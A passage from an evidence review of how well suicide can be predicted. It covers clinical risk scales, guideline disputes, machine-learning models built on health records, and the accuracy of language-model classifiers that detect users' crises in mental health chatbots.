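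The known risk factors are weak and common, which is one reason for the misses. Many psychiatric patients are depressed or have attempted suicide before, but few of them die by suicide. *Depression and hopelessness as risk factors for suicide ideation, attempts and death* (Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues) found an odds ratio of only 1.33 for death.

Combining risk factors has improved prediction surprisingly little. Large and colleagues found that combinations were not much stronger than individual factors such as past self-harm or hopelessness. Corke and colleagues found that, machine learning aside, models with two or three factors did as well as longer ones. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition* examined 483 hospital visits for self-harm and built a new scale from the best items of existing ones. The new scale scored 0.56 on a measure where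 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining factors probably helps so little because they overlap. Someone who is depressed is often hopeless too, so the second fact adds little to the first. Among people who have just harmed themselves, a history of self-harm can't distinguish one patient from another because they all have one, and Corke and colleagues found that models did worse in that group.

Timing may be another reason. If suicidal states come and go within hours, an assessment in January may be of little use in predicting a death in June. Franklin and Ribeiro attribute the weak predictions partly to the long follow-up in their studies, which averaged about ten years. If so, predictions should be better in shorter studies, but neither Large and colleagues nor Corke and colleagues found any relationship between the length of follow-up and the strength of prediction. The PPV can also be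 very low over short periods. Nielssen and colleagues cite a Danish study that followed psychiatric inpatients for about a month, in which only 0.14% of the high-risk group died by suicide.

This evidence doesn't show how well suicide can be predicted over hours or days, because Large and colleagues found no study with a follow-up of less than a month. The comparison is between months and years. Results from the Scale for Suicide Ideation weakly suggest that a single day's answers can mislead. Among the same 3,701 outpatients, questions about the worst point in a patient's life identified about 24 of the 30 who died, while questions about current thoughts identified about 16. With so few deaths, chance could explain much of the difference.

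Treatment may also hide correct predictions. If a clinician recognizes that a patient is in danger and the hospital keeps that patient alive, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Large and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened and that they can't tell from their data how often. Pokorny's figures allow a rough test. If treatment prevented half of the suicides that would otherwise have occurred in the high-risk group, and none in the other group, then 60 of the 803 high-risk patients would have died without it. The sensitivity would rise from 45% to 62%, but more than 92% of the high-risk labels would still be false. For half of the labels to have been correct, treatment would have had to prevent more than nine in ten of those deaths, and no known treatment comes near that. Lundahl (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, notes that even hospitalization,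 one of the most common responses to high risk, has no proven effect on suicide risk and may increase it for some patients.

Rarity explains most of the false alarms, and weak, overlapping risk factors are the best-supported explanation for the missed deaths. Treatment probably hides some correct predictions by preventing the deaths, but not enough to change the overall result. Rapid changes in a person's state are another plausible cause, but these studies could not test it. Corke and colleagues raise the possibility that much of the uncertainty comes from chance events rather than missing knowledge, in which case more information would not remove that part.

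### Where risk assessment does work

In Large and colleagues' pooled data, high-risk groups did have suicide rates about six times those of lower-risk groups, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But results varied enormously between studies, with odds ratios from 1.02, which is no better than chance, to 37. The researchers could not explain most of this variation, and they warn against applying the pooled figure to any particular hospital or method. A few methods may be much better than average, or may only have looked better in the patients on whom researchers developed them.

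Even the lower-risk group had a suicide rate of 0.9% over 63 months, which is about 170 suicides per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 13 times the general US rate in Bryan's example. Some researchers propose using the scales to identify patients who need less care. Lundahl objects that about half of the deaths occur among the patients a scale would select for less care.

Nielssen and colleagues argue that risk groups are of little use for choosing treatment, even when the groups' suicide rates really do differ. Nearly all high-risk patients will survive, so anything done to them because of the label has to be mild, and there is little reason to withhold something mild that works from the other patients. Nielssen and colleagues would therefore offer good care to all patients. Their argument is weaker where care is scarce, because a hospital that can't telephone every discharged patient may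 prefer to start with a group whose suicide rate is six times as high.

An assessment can also be useful even if it doesn't predict suicide, and the accuracy figures don't measure that benefit. Runeson and colleagues write that an assessment can be the start of efforts to prevent suicide. A clinician who asks about suicidal thoughts may learn what triggered them and what has helped before.

### What the guidelines recommend

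England has gone furthest in rejecting prediction. In 2022, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the country's clinical guidelines, published *Self-harm* (NG225). According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, it says clinicians should not use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who receives treatment or who goes home. NICE also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. The guideline is not mandatory.

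Staff should ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Mental health professionals should also write a "risk formulation", an account of the person's dangers, strengths and difficulties that leads to a care plan.

NICE had little evidence for this advice. According to its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), the committee looked for studies that compared patients who had received a risk assessment with patients who had not, and found none. It used two British studies instead, which compared the predictions of different kinds of staff but did not report suicides. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience, including cases in which services had refused treatment to people who were not "high risk". It also decided against recommending further research.

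Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticize NICE for drawing firm conclusions from so little evidence. They point out that its review left out a large literature on how accurately tools predict, and that nobody has tested whether tools cause more refusals of care than ordinary practice does. Fazel helped develop some of the newer tools, so he has an interest in the outcome, but their second point is still a good one. The reviews by Large, Runeson and their colleagues largely supply the accuracy evidence that NICE left out, at least for the older scales, but no comparable evidence supports the claim that the tools do more harm than good.

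In 2025 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, extended the advice to all mental health practitioners. *Staying safe from suicide*, a summary by the training company NB Medical, reports that one of the reasons given was that, of the people in contact with mental health services who died by suicide, 80% had been judged low risk at their last appointment. This figure can't be interpreted without knowing what share of all patients clinicians judge to be low risk. If that share is also 80%, the judgments have no predictive value. If it is 95%, they are informative, because the other 5% of patients account for 20% of the deaths.

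In 2016, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists took a position like NICE's, but American authorities have not. Seyedsalehi and Fazel report that the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, in their 2024 guideline, treat screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care but leave open whether prediction models reduce suicides. Lundahl writes that risk assessments are still mandatory in many countries, including the United States, and that a clinician who omits one may face a lawsuit or criticism from regulators.

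The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different tasks. Screening can mean asking every patient about suicidal thoughts and responding to the answers, which requires no forecast. NICE rejects the practice of assigning patients a risk level and allocating treatment by it, which does require one. American guidance has often combined the two tasks. For example, Woodford and colleagues describe a five-step protocol from a federal health agency in which clinicians first ask about suicide, then determine a risk level and choose a matching intervention.

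### Why risk assessment persists

Clinicians have often continued to rate risk after being advised to stop. NICE discouraged the practice in a 2011 guideline. Woodford and colleagues cite a later survey of 32 British hospitals in which 41% of emergency departments and 69% of mental health services used forms they had devised locally and never validated.

Lundahl suggests that risk assessment survives because it works as a ritual, meaning a formal, repeated act that has symbolic value and serves a social purpose. It gives staff a sense of control over something frightening and shows the public that psychiatry is doing something about suicide. It also produces a record, so after a patient dies, investigators can check whether the clinician completed the assessment, which is much easier than judging whether the care was good. Clinicians who fear blame therefore have a reason to fill in the form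 even if they doubt its value. They may also admit patients to hospital, sometimes by force, to protect themselves. Lundahl considers the practice indefensible because these benefits go to institutions while patients bear the harm.

Courts can reinforce the belief that suicide is predictable. Nielssen and colleagues cite a British case in which experts estimated a patient's chance of dying by suicide within days of leaving hospital at between 5% and 70%. In Large and colleagues' data, high-risk patients had a 5.5% chance of dying by suicide over more than five years.

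Lundahl offers the ritual account as a hypothesis, based on other people's research and not on a study of clinicians' motives. It fits the use of unvalidated forms, since a form can protect the person who signs it even if it predicts nothing. But risk categories also persist because services with too few beds and appointments have to choose between patients, and a category lets them choose quickly. NICE wants them to choose by need instead. That avoids a forecast, but it takes a fuller assessment and more staff time, which are also in short supply.

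## Do machine-learning models predict suicide better?

Clinicians and questionnaires usually combine a handful of facts about a patient. A machine-learning model can combine hundreds, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits from the past five years. It learns how to weight each one from the records of earlier patients, some of whom later harmed themselves. If the older methods failed because each risk factor is weak, a model that uses far more of them might succeed.

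Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 64 statistical models tested on more than 14 million people in five countries. Most models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or higher, but for most, the PPV for death by suicide was 1% or less. The reviewers concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

### What 53 studies found

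Matthew Spittal and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, published in *PLOS Medicine* in September 2025. They reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of self-harm. They counted only self-harm treated at a hospital and excluded studies that relied on patients' own reports. Where a study gave results for several thresholds, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores.

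| Outcome | Study design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

A cohort study covers everyone in a group, such as all of a hospital's patients, and records who later has the outcome. In a case-control study, researchers pick people who had the outcome and compare them with a chosen group who did not. The PPVs are calculated using base rates typical of the cohort studies: 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for the two combined.

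In their plain-language summary, Spittal and colleagues write that the algorithms misclassify more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk. In the cohort studies, the pooled sensitivities were 45% and 46%, so the algorithms missed slightly more than half, but the confidence intervals include 50% and "about half" would be safer. In the case-control studies, the algorithms missed 18%. The share missed also depends on the threshold for classifying someone as high risk.

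The summary also describes the algorithms as no better than traditional risk scales, which is harder to reconcile with the figures. The algorithms' likelihood ratio for suicide is 9.9, compared with about 2.7 for the older methods that Large and colleagues pooled. A stricter threshold explains part of the difference, but the odds ratio, which depends less on the threshold, is also higher (about 16 versus 4.8).

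The comparison is still biased in the algorithms' favor, because Large and colleagues studied only psychiatric patients, whereas nearly half of the newer studies covered the general population or general patients. In those broader groups, a model can score better by distinguishing people with severe mental illness from people with none, which is easier than distinguishing one psychiatric patient from another. The likelihood ratio of 9.9 may also be too high, because one of the twelve estimates behind it is above 850, while the other eleven are between 1.8 and about 13.

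### The same model in different populations

With a likelihood ratio of ten, a flag can be nearly worthless or fairly informative, depending on the base rate. Spittal and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to six populations:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV at a likelihood ratio of 10 | PPV at a likelihood ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
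| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% | 43% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The 66% in the last row is probably unachievable in practice. Hospitals most need predictions for the first days and weeks after discharge. Of people who leave a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. With a base rate of 2.1%, even a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a PPV of only 30%.

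The likelihood ratio also tends to fall when every patient is already at high risk. One study in the review followed 3,790 people in Iran who had previously attempted suicide, and its model predicted suicide with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If a model for repeat self-harm did no better, the PPV in the last row would be about 26%. Designers therefore can't assume a model will stay as accurate when they move it to a population with a high base rate.

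### Why models look better on paper

Papers about these models usually emphasize the area under the curve (AUC), also called the C index. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Because each comparison is between one person who has the outcome and one who does not, the AUC does not reflect how rare the outcome is.

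*Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* shows how little a high AUC can mean in practice. One model in the study had an AUC of 0.86 for suicide within 90 days. To find half of the people who died, clinicians would have had to evaluate about 1,440 patients for each person found, though there were so few deaths that the true number could be anywhere from 146 to 3,904. The health service's existing screening had found none of the people who died.

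Case-control studies add a second distortion, because the researchers decide how common the outcome is in the sample. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) studied 5,167 adults at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose records contained a code for self-injury. Experts judged that 3,250 of them had attempted suicide. The model's PPV was about 80%, but a model that flagged everybody would have reached 63%. Spittal and colleagues put its likelihood ratio at 2.3. At their base rate of 2.1% for self-harm, that gives a PPV of about 5%.

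Bayes' rule can correct a PPV for an artificial base rate, but not for an unrepresentative comparison group. If few patients in that group resemble the cases, the model will separate the two groups more easily than it could in a clinic. This may be why the case-control studies of self-harm had a pooled AUC of 0.93 and the cohort studies only 0.80. The two sets of studies covered different patients, though, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

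The Vanderbilt group trained a model on 3,250 suicide attempts and 12,695 adults with no history of an attempt, and it had an AUC of 0.90 on those data. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) later tested it for 296 days in the medical center's live records system, where it scored 77,973 patients without clinicians seeing the scores. The AUC for a suicide attempt within 30 days fell to 0.80, and in psychiatric settings it was 0.54, barely better than chance. In the group with the highest scores, there was one attempt for every 271 flags, a PPV of 0.4%.

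Walsh and colleagues consider 271 acceptable because the score takes no staff time and would lead only to a short conversation about suicide. They also report that, at sites that did not already screen everyone, the lowest-scoring group had at most one attempt per 12,000 predictions. They suggest that staff could skip face-to-face screening for patients like these.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) examined 167 models in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. Several used a patient's data right up to the first suicidal event, so they could never work in a clinic, where nobody can identify that moment in advance. When developing 41 of the models, researchers rebalanced the data to make the outcome look more common, but they adjusted only one of those models back to the real base rate. Without that adjustment, a model exaggerates everyone's risk. The reviewers rated all 167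 development studies at high risk of bias, and only 14 of the models had been tested on other data.

### What the top 5% is worth

Even so, Seyedsalehi and colleagues are more hopeful than Spittal's group. They found five models that still performed well on new data, and they argue that pessimism about predicting suicide is not based on evidence. They point out that the typical AUC is similar to that of models in heart and lung medicine. Fazel, one of the reviewers, has helped develop tools for predicting suicide.

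Four of the five models come from *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which used the records of almost three million patients in seven American health systems. These patients made about 20 million visits to mental health clinics or to primary care with a mental health diagnosis. The models drew on 313 possible predictors. The strongest predictors of suicide attempts included earlier attempts, psychiatric and substance use diagnoses, emergency or inpatient care, and answers to the suicide question in the PHQ-9.

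Among mental health visits, the 5% with the highest scores preceded 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicides in the next 90 days. But after those visits, only 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. At that 5% threshold, the model would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 visits. About 13 of the flagged visits would precede a suicide, and another 14 suicides would follow visits it had not flagged.

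The two descriptions are consistent. The share of deaths that occur in the top 5% of predicted risk is the model's sensitivity at that threshold. A sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of about 95% give a likelihood ratio of about ten, similar to the pooled figure for suicide.

Simon and colleagues accept that a PPV of 5.4% would be inadequate for a diagnosis, but they point out that the tools doctors use to predict strokes and heart attacks have similar PPVs, often for events over many years rather than 90 days. The health systems in the study already recommended a full suicide assessment for patients whose PHQ-9 answers implied a 2% to 3% risk of an attempt. By that standard, a predicted risk of 5% justifies an assessment too. For the top 1% of scores, where the risk exceeds 10%, the researchers recommend a safety plan.

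This argument works for suicide attempts, where later tests found the predicted risks reasonably accurate, although one model needed adjustment at a new site. It is weaker for deaths, since Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that in one such test, the suicide models overestimated risk two- to fourfold among patients with the highest scores.

The number of deaths a health system could prevent depends on what it does for the patients it flags. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* simulated a model with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Regular contact and follow-up for flagged patients would lower the suicide rate from 15.3 per 100,000 people a year by 0.5, while cognitive behavioral therapy would lower it by 1.6. The model would flag about 5,000 of every 100,000 people, so roughly 3,000 people would need therapy to prevent one death,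 though therapy would also prevent many nonfatal attempts.

In the simulation, follow-up was cost-effective at 95% specificity if sensitivity was at least 17%, while the much more expensive therapy required at least 36%. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* (Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that a model with a low PPV can still save lives if it is cheap to run on many people and the help it triggers works. The US Department of Veterans Affairs already runs an outreach program based on such a model.

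Spittal and colleagues object that expensive care would go mostly to people who did not need it, while most of the people who later harmed themselves would fall below the threshold and miss out. This objection is strong if a low score is a reason to withhold care, but weaker if the score only adds a phone call to the care that everyone receives.

### Models against clinicians

Few studies have tested an algorithm and ordinary screening on the same patients. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 at a children's emergency department. Staff asked most of them standard questions about suicide, and 8.1% screened positive. The researchers set their algorithm to flag the same share. Over the next six months to two and a half years, hospital staff treated 495 of the patients for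 a suicide attempt. The algorithm had flagged 51% of these 495 patients, and the questions had flagged 37%. The PPV, the share of flagged patients who were later treated for an attempt, was 16% for the algorithm and 11% for the questions.

The comparison may have slightly disadvantaged the screening questions. Patients who screened positive were supposed to receive further assessment and help, which may have prevented some attempts. The researchers also counted patients whom staff had not screened as negative. The two methods often identified different people, and together they found 62% of those who later attempted suicide.

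Among adult emergency patients, *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* found that the AUC for predicting an attempt within a month was 0.67 for clinicians and slightly higher for a model based on health records. These comparisons suggest that algorithms have a modest advantage over clinicians and questionnaires.

More elaborate models have not improved prediction much. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simple model of suicide attempts with versions that used more advanced methods and more detail about timing. For mental health visits, the AUC ranged only from 0.846 to 0.858. Among the top 1% of scores, the PPV rose from 10.4% to 11.1%. A 2025 study in Spittal's review applied TransformEHR, a neural network with the same basic design as a language model, to the records of 126,800 veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients. It identified 45% of the suicides in the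 next 180 days, with a PPV of 1.6%.

### Predicting from language

Health records leave out much of what drives people to suicide. Simon and colleagues had no data on job loss, bereavement or the end of a relationship, and they expected such information to improve prediction. Clinicians often record these events in their notes, and patients may mention them to a chatbot.

Lee, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt*, studied 4,661 people who had come to an emergency department with suicidal ideation and then gone home. They searched clinicians' notes for signs of homelessness, money problems, chronic stress, isolation, loneliness and childhood adversity. At the main hospitals, a model based on diagnoses and other coded records had a PPV of 9% among the top tenth of scores. Adding the notes raised the PPV to 14% and sensitivity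 from 16% to 28%. At three rural hospitals, the PPV rose from 4% to 11%.

These gains are based on very few people. The main test set contained about 32 patients who attempted suicide, so the higher sensitivity meant finding nine of them instead of five. At the rural hospitals, it meant finding four of 34 instead of two.

The study's base rates are more relevant to chatbots. Every patient had suicidal thoughts serious enough to appear in an emergency record, yet only 4.7% at the main hospitals and 2.7% at the rural ones had a recorded attempt within 90 days. A classifier that recognized suicidal ideation perfectly would have flagged all of them, and at least 95% of those flagged would have had no recorded attempt in that period. Treatment may have prevented some attempts, and others may not have been recorded. Chatbot users who mention suicide may also face a different risk from people who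 go to an emergency department.

One text-based study in Spittal's review did far better. Its model used the medical records of 82,500 American veterans of the 1991 Gulf War to predict self-harm with a PPV of 60%, though it identified only 27% of cases. No other full cohort in the review had a PPV above 35%, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Patients' own words are closer to what a chatbot receives. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Christine Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) used intake forms from Brightside, an American online mental health care company. New patients describe their feelings on the form, usually in about 50 words. Six senior clinicians and OpenAI's GPT-4 read these answers and predicted whether each patient would report suicidal ideation with a plan during treatment. One part of the test included 120 patients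 who later reported this, after an average of 63 days, and 200 who never reported any suicidal thoughts.

| Predictor of later ideation with a plan | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, intake text only | 40% | 59% |
| GPT-4, intake text only | 46% | 48% |
| Clinicians, text and history of attempts | 46% | 69% |
| GPT-4, text and history of attempts | 74% | 48% |
| History of attempts alone | 33% | 74% |

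Because 37.5% of these patients were cases, flagging patients at random would have given a PPV of 37.5%, not far below GPT-4's 48%. The last row shows the result of using a single question, whether the patient had ever attempted suicide. A yes was correct more often than a flag from GPT-4 or the clinicians, but it identified fewer cases. The researchers had also made the task easier by leaving out patients who had suicidal thoughts but never a plan.

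GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors might predict better from the same text. But 50 words written two months earlier may not contain the information needed. The clinicians and the model were also predicting what patients would later report on a questionnaire, so the study can't show whether either could predict an attempt.

Velupillai and colleagues saw social media as a way to reach the many people who die by suicide without ever having a mental health assessment. Chatbots could also reach some of these people, and users may describe a breakup or a lost job to a chatbot on the day it happens. But a chatbot company usually lacks the diagnoses and hospital history that were among the strongest predictors in Simon's models.

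The 53 studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed used health records, insurance claims, registries and surveys. None used chatbot conversations, so the studies can't settle which matters more. A direct test would have to link conversations to hospital and death records. At an annual suicide rate of 13 per 100,000, researchers would need to follow about 770,000 users for a year to expect 100 deaths.

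## How accurately can a classifier recognise a crisis that a user expresses?

The poor record of suicide prediction may matter less for chatbots, because a crisis classifier only has to recognize what someone is saying now, not forecast a death. This is the main reply to pessimists about crisis detection, and it has good support. Much of the evidence of an expressed crisis is in the conversation itself. Expressed crises are also much more common than deaths. OpenAI estimates that 1,500 users per million show explicit signs of crisis in a week, about 600 times the number who would die by suicide in a week at the US rate in Bryan's example.

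Researchers measure how accurately a classifier recognises an expressed crisis by checking how often it agrees with experts' labels. Even perfect agreement would not show how much danger the user was in.

### Clear statements

Classifiers do best on unambiguous cases. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested the classifier used by Sona, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs the first author. The classifier is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, instructed to read each finished conversation and raise an alert if it contains evidence of suicidal ideation or imminent harm. It flagged all 58 test dialogues in which clinicians had found active, ongoing suicidal ideation. Among 309 dialogues with no ongoing crisis and no warning sign, it raised two false alarms, a specificity of 99.4%.

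The test left out 233 of the 600 dialogues in a public test set. These included passive wishes to be dead, self-harm and early hints of trouble, which a classifier is most likely to get wrong. The test therefore shows that the classifier can separate the clearest crises from conversations with no sign of one.

*Copewell* (2026) describes a wellness chatbot that reportedly passed all 30 of its crisis detection scenarios. But some of these were exaggerated complaints designed to provoke false alarms, so fewer than 30 were real crises, and the true miss rate could easily be 10% or more. The system scored only 68% on the exaggerated complaints.

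### Hints, timing and severity

People in crisis often bring it up gradually. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) built the set of 600 dialogues in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* to test whether models can follow them. They took Reddit posts, many about suicide, self-harm or abuse, and had GPT-5 rewrite each one as a conversation of about 15 turns. They varied how early the crisis became explicit. Four mental health professionals then marked the first ambiguous sign of a crisis and the turn at which its nature became clear.

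A model had to find the right turn, name the kind of crisis and decide whether it was ongoing or past. The best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 63% of the experts' labels, and about half of the labels it assigned were correct. When scored on the dialogue as a whole, regardless of the exact turn, it found 77%, and about 64% of its labels were correct. These figures aren't comparable with Sona's, because this task requires much more than a yes or no. Training on similar material raised the share of labels that one open model found at the right turn from 42% to 55%.

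Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. One user said they were "officially 100 days clean", and none of the six models with published answers recognised the implied history of self-harm. Another user mentioned wounds without yet explaining them, and most of the models concluded that they were self-inflicted. A third described an abusive former partner in the past tense. All six models classified the abuse as past, but the clinicians judged it ongoing.

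To change a chatbot's behavior during a conversation, a classifier must recognise the crisis before the conversation ends. Sona's classifier runs afterwards, so it can use the full transcript but can't affect what the chatbot said.

Models miss more crises when users express them indirectly. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test about people who care for relatives, four models recognized an average of 37% of explicit crisis statements and 14% of masked ones, such as a carer's remark that she didn't know how much longer she could go on. The absolute figures deserve little weight because they come from provisional scoring by a language model, and 37% is far below what other tests find for explicit statements. The gap between them is more believable because all four models did worse on masked statements. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes the same weakness with teenagers,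 who often speak indirectly and scatter the signs over several messages.

Models are also worse at grading danger than at noticing a disclosure. In *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, language models rated 100 transcripts from a German crisis helpline for young people. They identified only 38% to 44% of the high-risk cases, with a specificity of about 80%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about two, slightly worse than the 2.7 that Large and colleagues found for older methods of predicting suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviewed eleven studies and concluded that chatbots agree with experts about very low and very high risk but consistently fail to distinguish the levels in between. A company that sets several thresholds needs a model that can distinguish those intermediate levels.

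### Results from real conversations

Written test cases may be tidier than what people actually type. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 real sessions from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people. Three trained raters sorted the sessions into no suicidal thoughts, suicidal ideation, and more advanced involvement, such as considering a method or making preparations. The classifier was very good at separating sessions without suicidal thoughts from the rest (AUC 0.96), but less good at identifying ideation (0.85) and advanced involvement (0.87).

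The classifier put 79% of the test sessions in the right category, but the mix of sessions was artificial. The researchers had duplicated sessions from the rarer categories until all three were equally common, and had excluded sessions that were too short to assess. The language features that made the classifier more likely to flag a session included negation, self-reference, absolutist wording and expressions of low self-esteem, all of which are common in people who are unhappy but not suicidal.

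*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* reports a much larger comparison, from a service where human moderators start a safety protocol when they think a user is at risk and an AI model flags possible cases for them. The model flagged 12,602 of the cases in which moderators started the protocol and missed 1,799. It also flagged 14,735 cases in which they did not. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, its specificity 90.5% and its PPV 46%.

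The model and the moderators agreed 90.3% of the time, but a model that never flagged anyone would have agreed with them 91.5% of the time. The 90.3% may also overstate the model's accuracy, because the moderators worked with its flags, and a flag could have prompted them to start the protocol.

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Beyond Simulations*, the audit of the mental health chatbot Ash. Ash has two safeguards. The model that writes the replies is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner. The researchers used a separate language model as a judge to check 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025 for crises that the classifier had missed.

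The judge flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had already caught 456 of them, so clinicians read the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk of suicide or self-harm in 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had offered crisis resources without the classifier's help. It offered none in the other three, which were all about self-harm without suicidal intent.

The researchers report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But many of the 800 conversations were not crises, so the rate among real crises must be higher. Six of the 600 conversations in the audit's random sample were real cases, which suggests about 200 in the full 20,000. Three failures in 200 would be 1.5%, which is still low.

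If there were about 200 real cases, as the same estimate suggests, the classifier missed 80 of them, or two in five. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total could be a little over 400, but even then the classifier would have missed nearly one in five. Ash's good overall result depended on the chatbot, which picked up things the classifier missed. One user had invented a code in which shapes and colors stood for suicidal thoughts and their intensity. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the message, but the chatbot recognized the meaning and offered help.

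The audit also gives a practical example of a threshold. The judge read each conversation four times, and its answers sometimes varied. In September, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had not. Of the 276 they read, 231 contained no risk. The clinicians couldn't keep up with the number of reviews, so in December they read only conversations flagged at least three times, and about half of those (33 of 68) contained no risk. The stricter rule probably missed few crises in which the user received no resources, since there were none among the 318 conversations flagged only once or twice in September.

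Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company has funded the research of a fifth. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data, and they may differ from those who declined.

The next table applies three of these results to OpenAI's estimate of the weekly base rate among ChatGPT users. The last column assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same.

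| Detector | Share of cases in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in the test | PPV at a base rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sona's classifier, clear cases only | 16% | 100% | 99.4% | 97% | 19% |
| Ash's judge, random conversations | 1% | 100% | 99.2% | 55% | 15% |
| Peer support model | 8.5% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 46% | 1.4% |

On a mental health service where one conversation in 100 involves risk, more than half of a good detector's alarms can be correct. At the lower rate on a general chatbot, about one in six of the same detector's alarms would be correct, which is still far better than any forecast of suicide in the general population. These figures are uncertain because small differences in specificity change them greatly. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity of Sona's classifier runs from 97.7% to 99.8%, so at a base rate of 0.15%, anywhere from 6% to 43%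 of its alarms would be correct.

### When experts disagree

All of these results depend on treating the experts' labels as correct, but experts often disagree. The clinicians who labeled Byun and colleagues' dialogues had agreement scores between 0.51 and 0.75 on the turns marked as crises, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When two clinicians disagreed, a third labeled the turn and the majority decided. If all three gave different answers, the most senior expert's label counted, so some of the "correct" labels are one person's opinion.

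Clinicians agree more when they have a detailed scoring guide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested such a guide, VERA-MH, on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behavior, including whether it noticed signs of risk and whether it asked about them directly. Their agreement score was 0.77. They were unanimous on 75% of the ratings and split two to one on nearly all the rest. A language model using the same guide had an agreement score of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view.

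A model can evidently apply a written standard about as consistently as clinicians do. But VERA-MH measures how a chatbot behaves, and a good score for the model that judges the chatbot is not evidence that this model can tell which real users are in crisis. Language models played the users, and the clinicians had mixed opinions about how realistic these simulated users were. The researchers and the clinicians all work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH.

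Models also disagree with each other. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) had three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judge 3,000 chatbot messages from 20 scripted scenarios. The models agreed fairly well about whether a conversation contained a crisis, with an agreement score of 0.80, compared with 0.24 for how empathetic the chatbot had been. They were split on 204 of the 3,000 messages, but one model flagged 10.7% of the messages, another 12.0% and the third 16.2%. A company using one of these models to count crises could therefore get a count about 50% higher by switching to another.

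The study can't establish which of the three rates is closest to the truth. Its human standard came from one psychologist, who had helped design the test and rated 201 messages. The models could also agree because they make the same mistakes. In an earlier project, *CRADLE Bench* (2025), three models labeled 4,287 Reddit posts by type of crisis, and all three agreed on only 71% of them.

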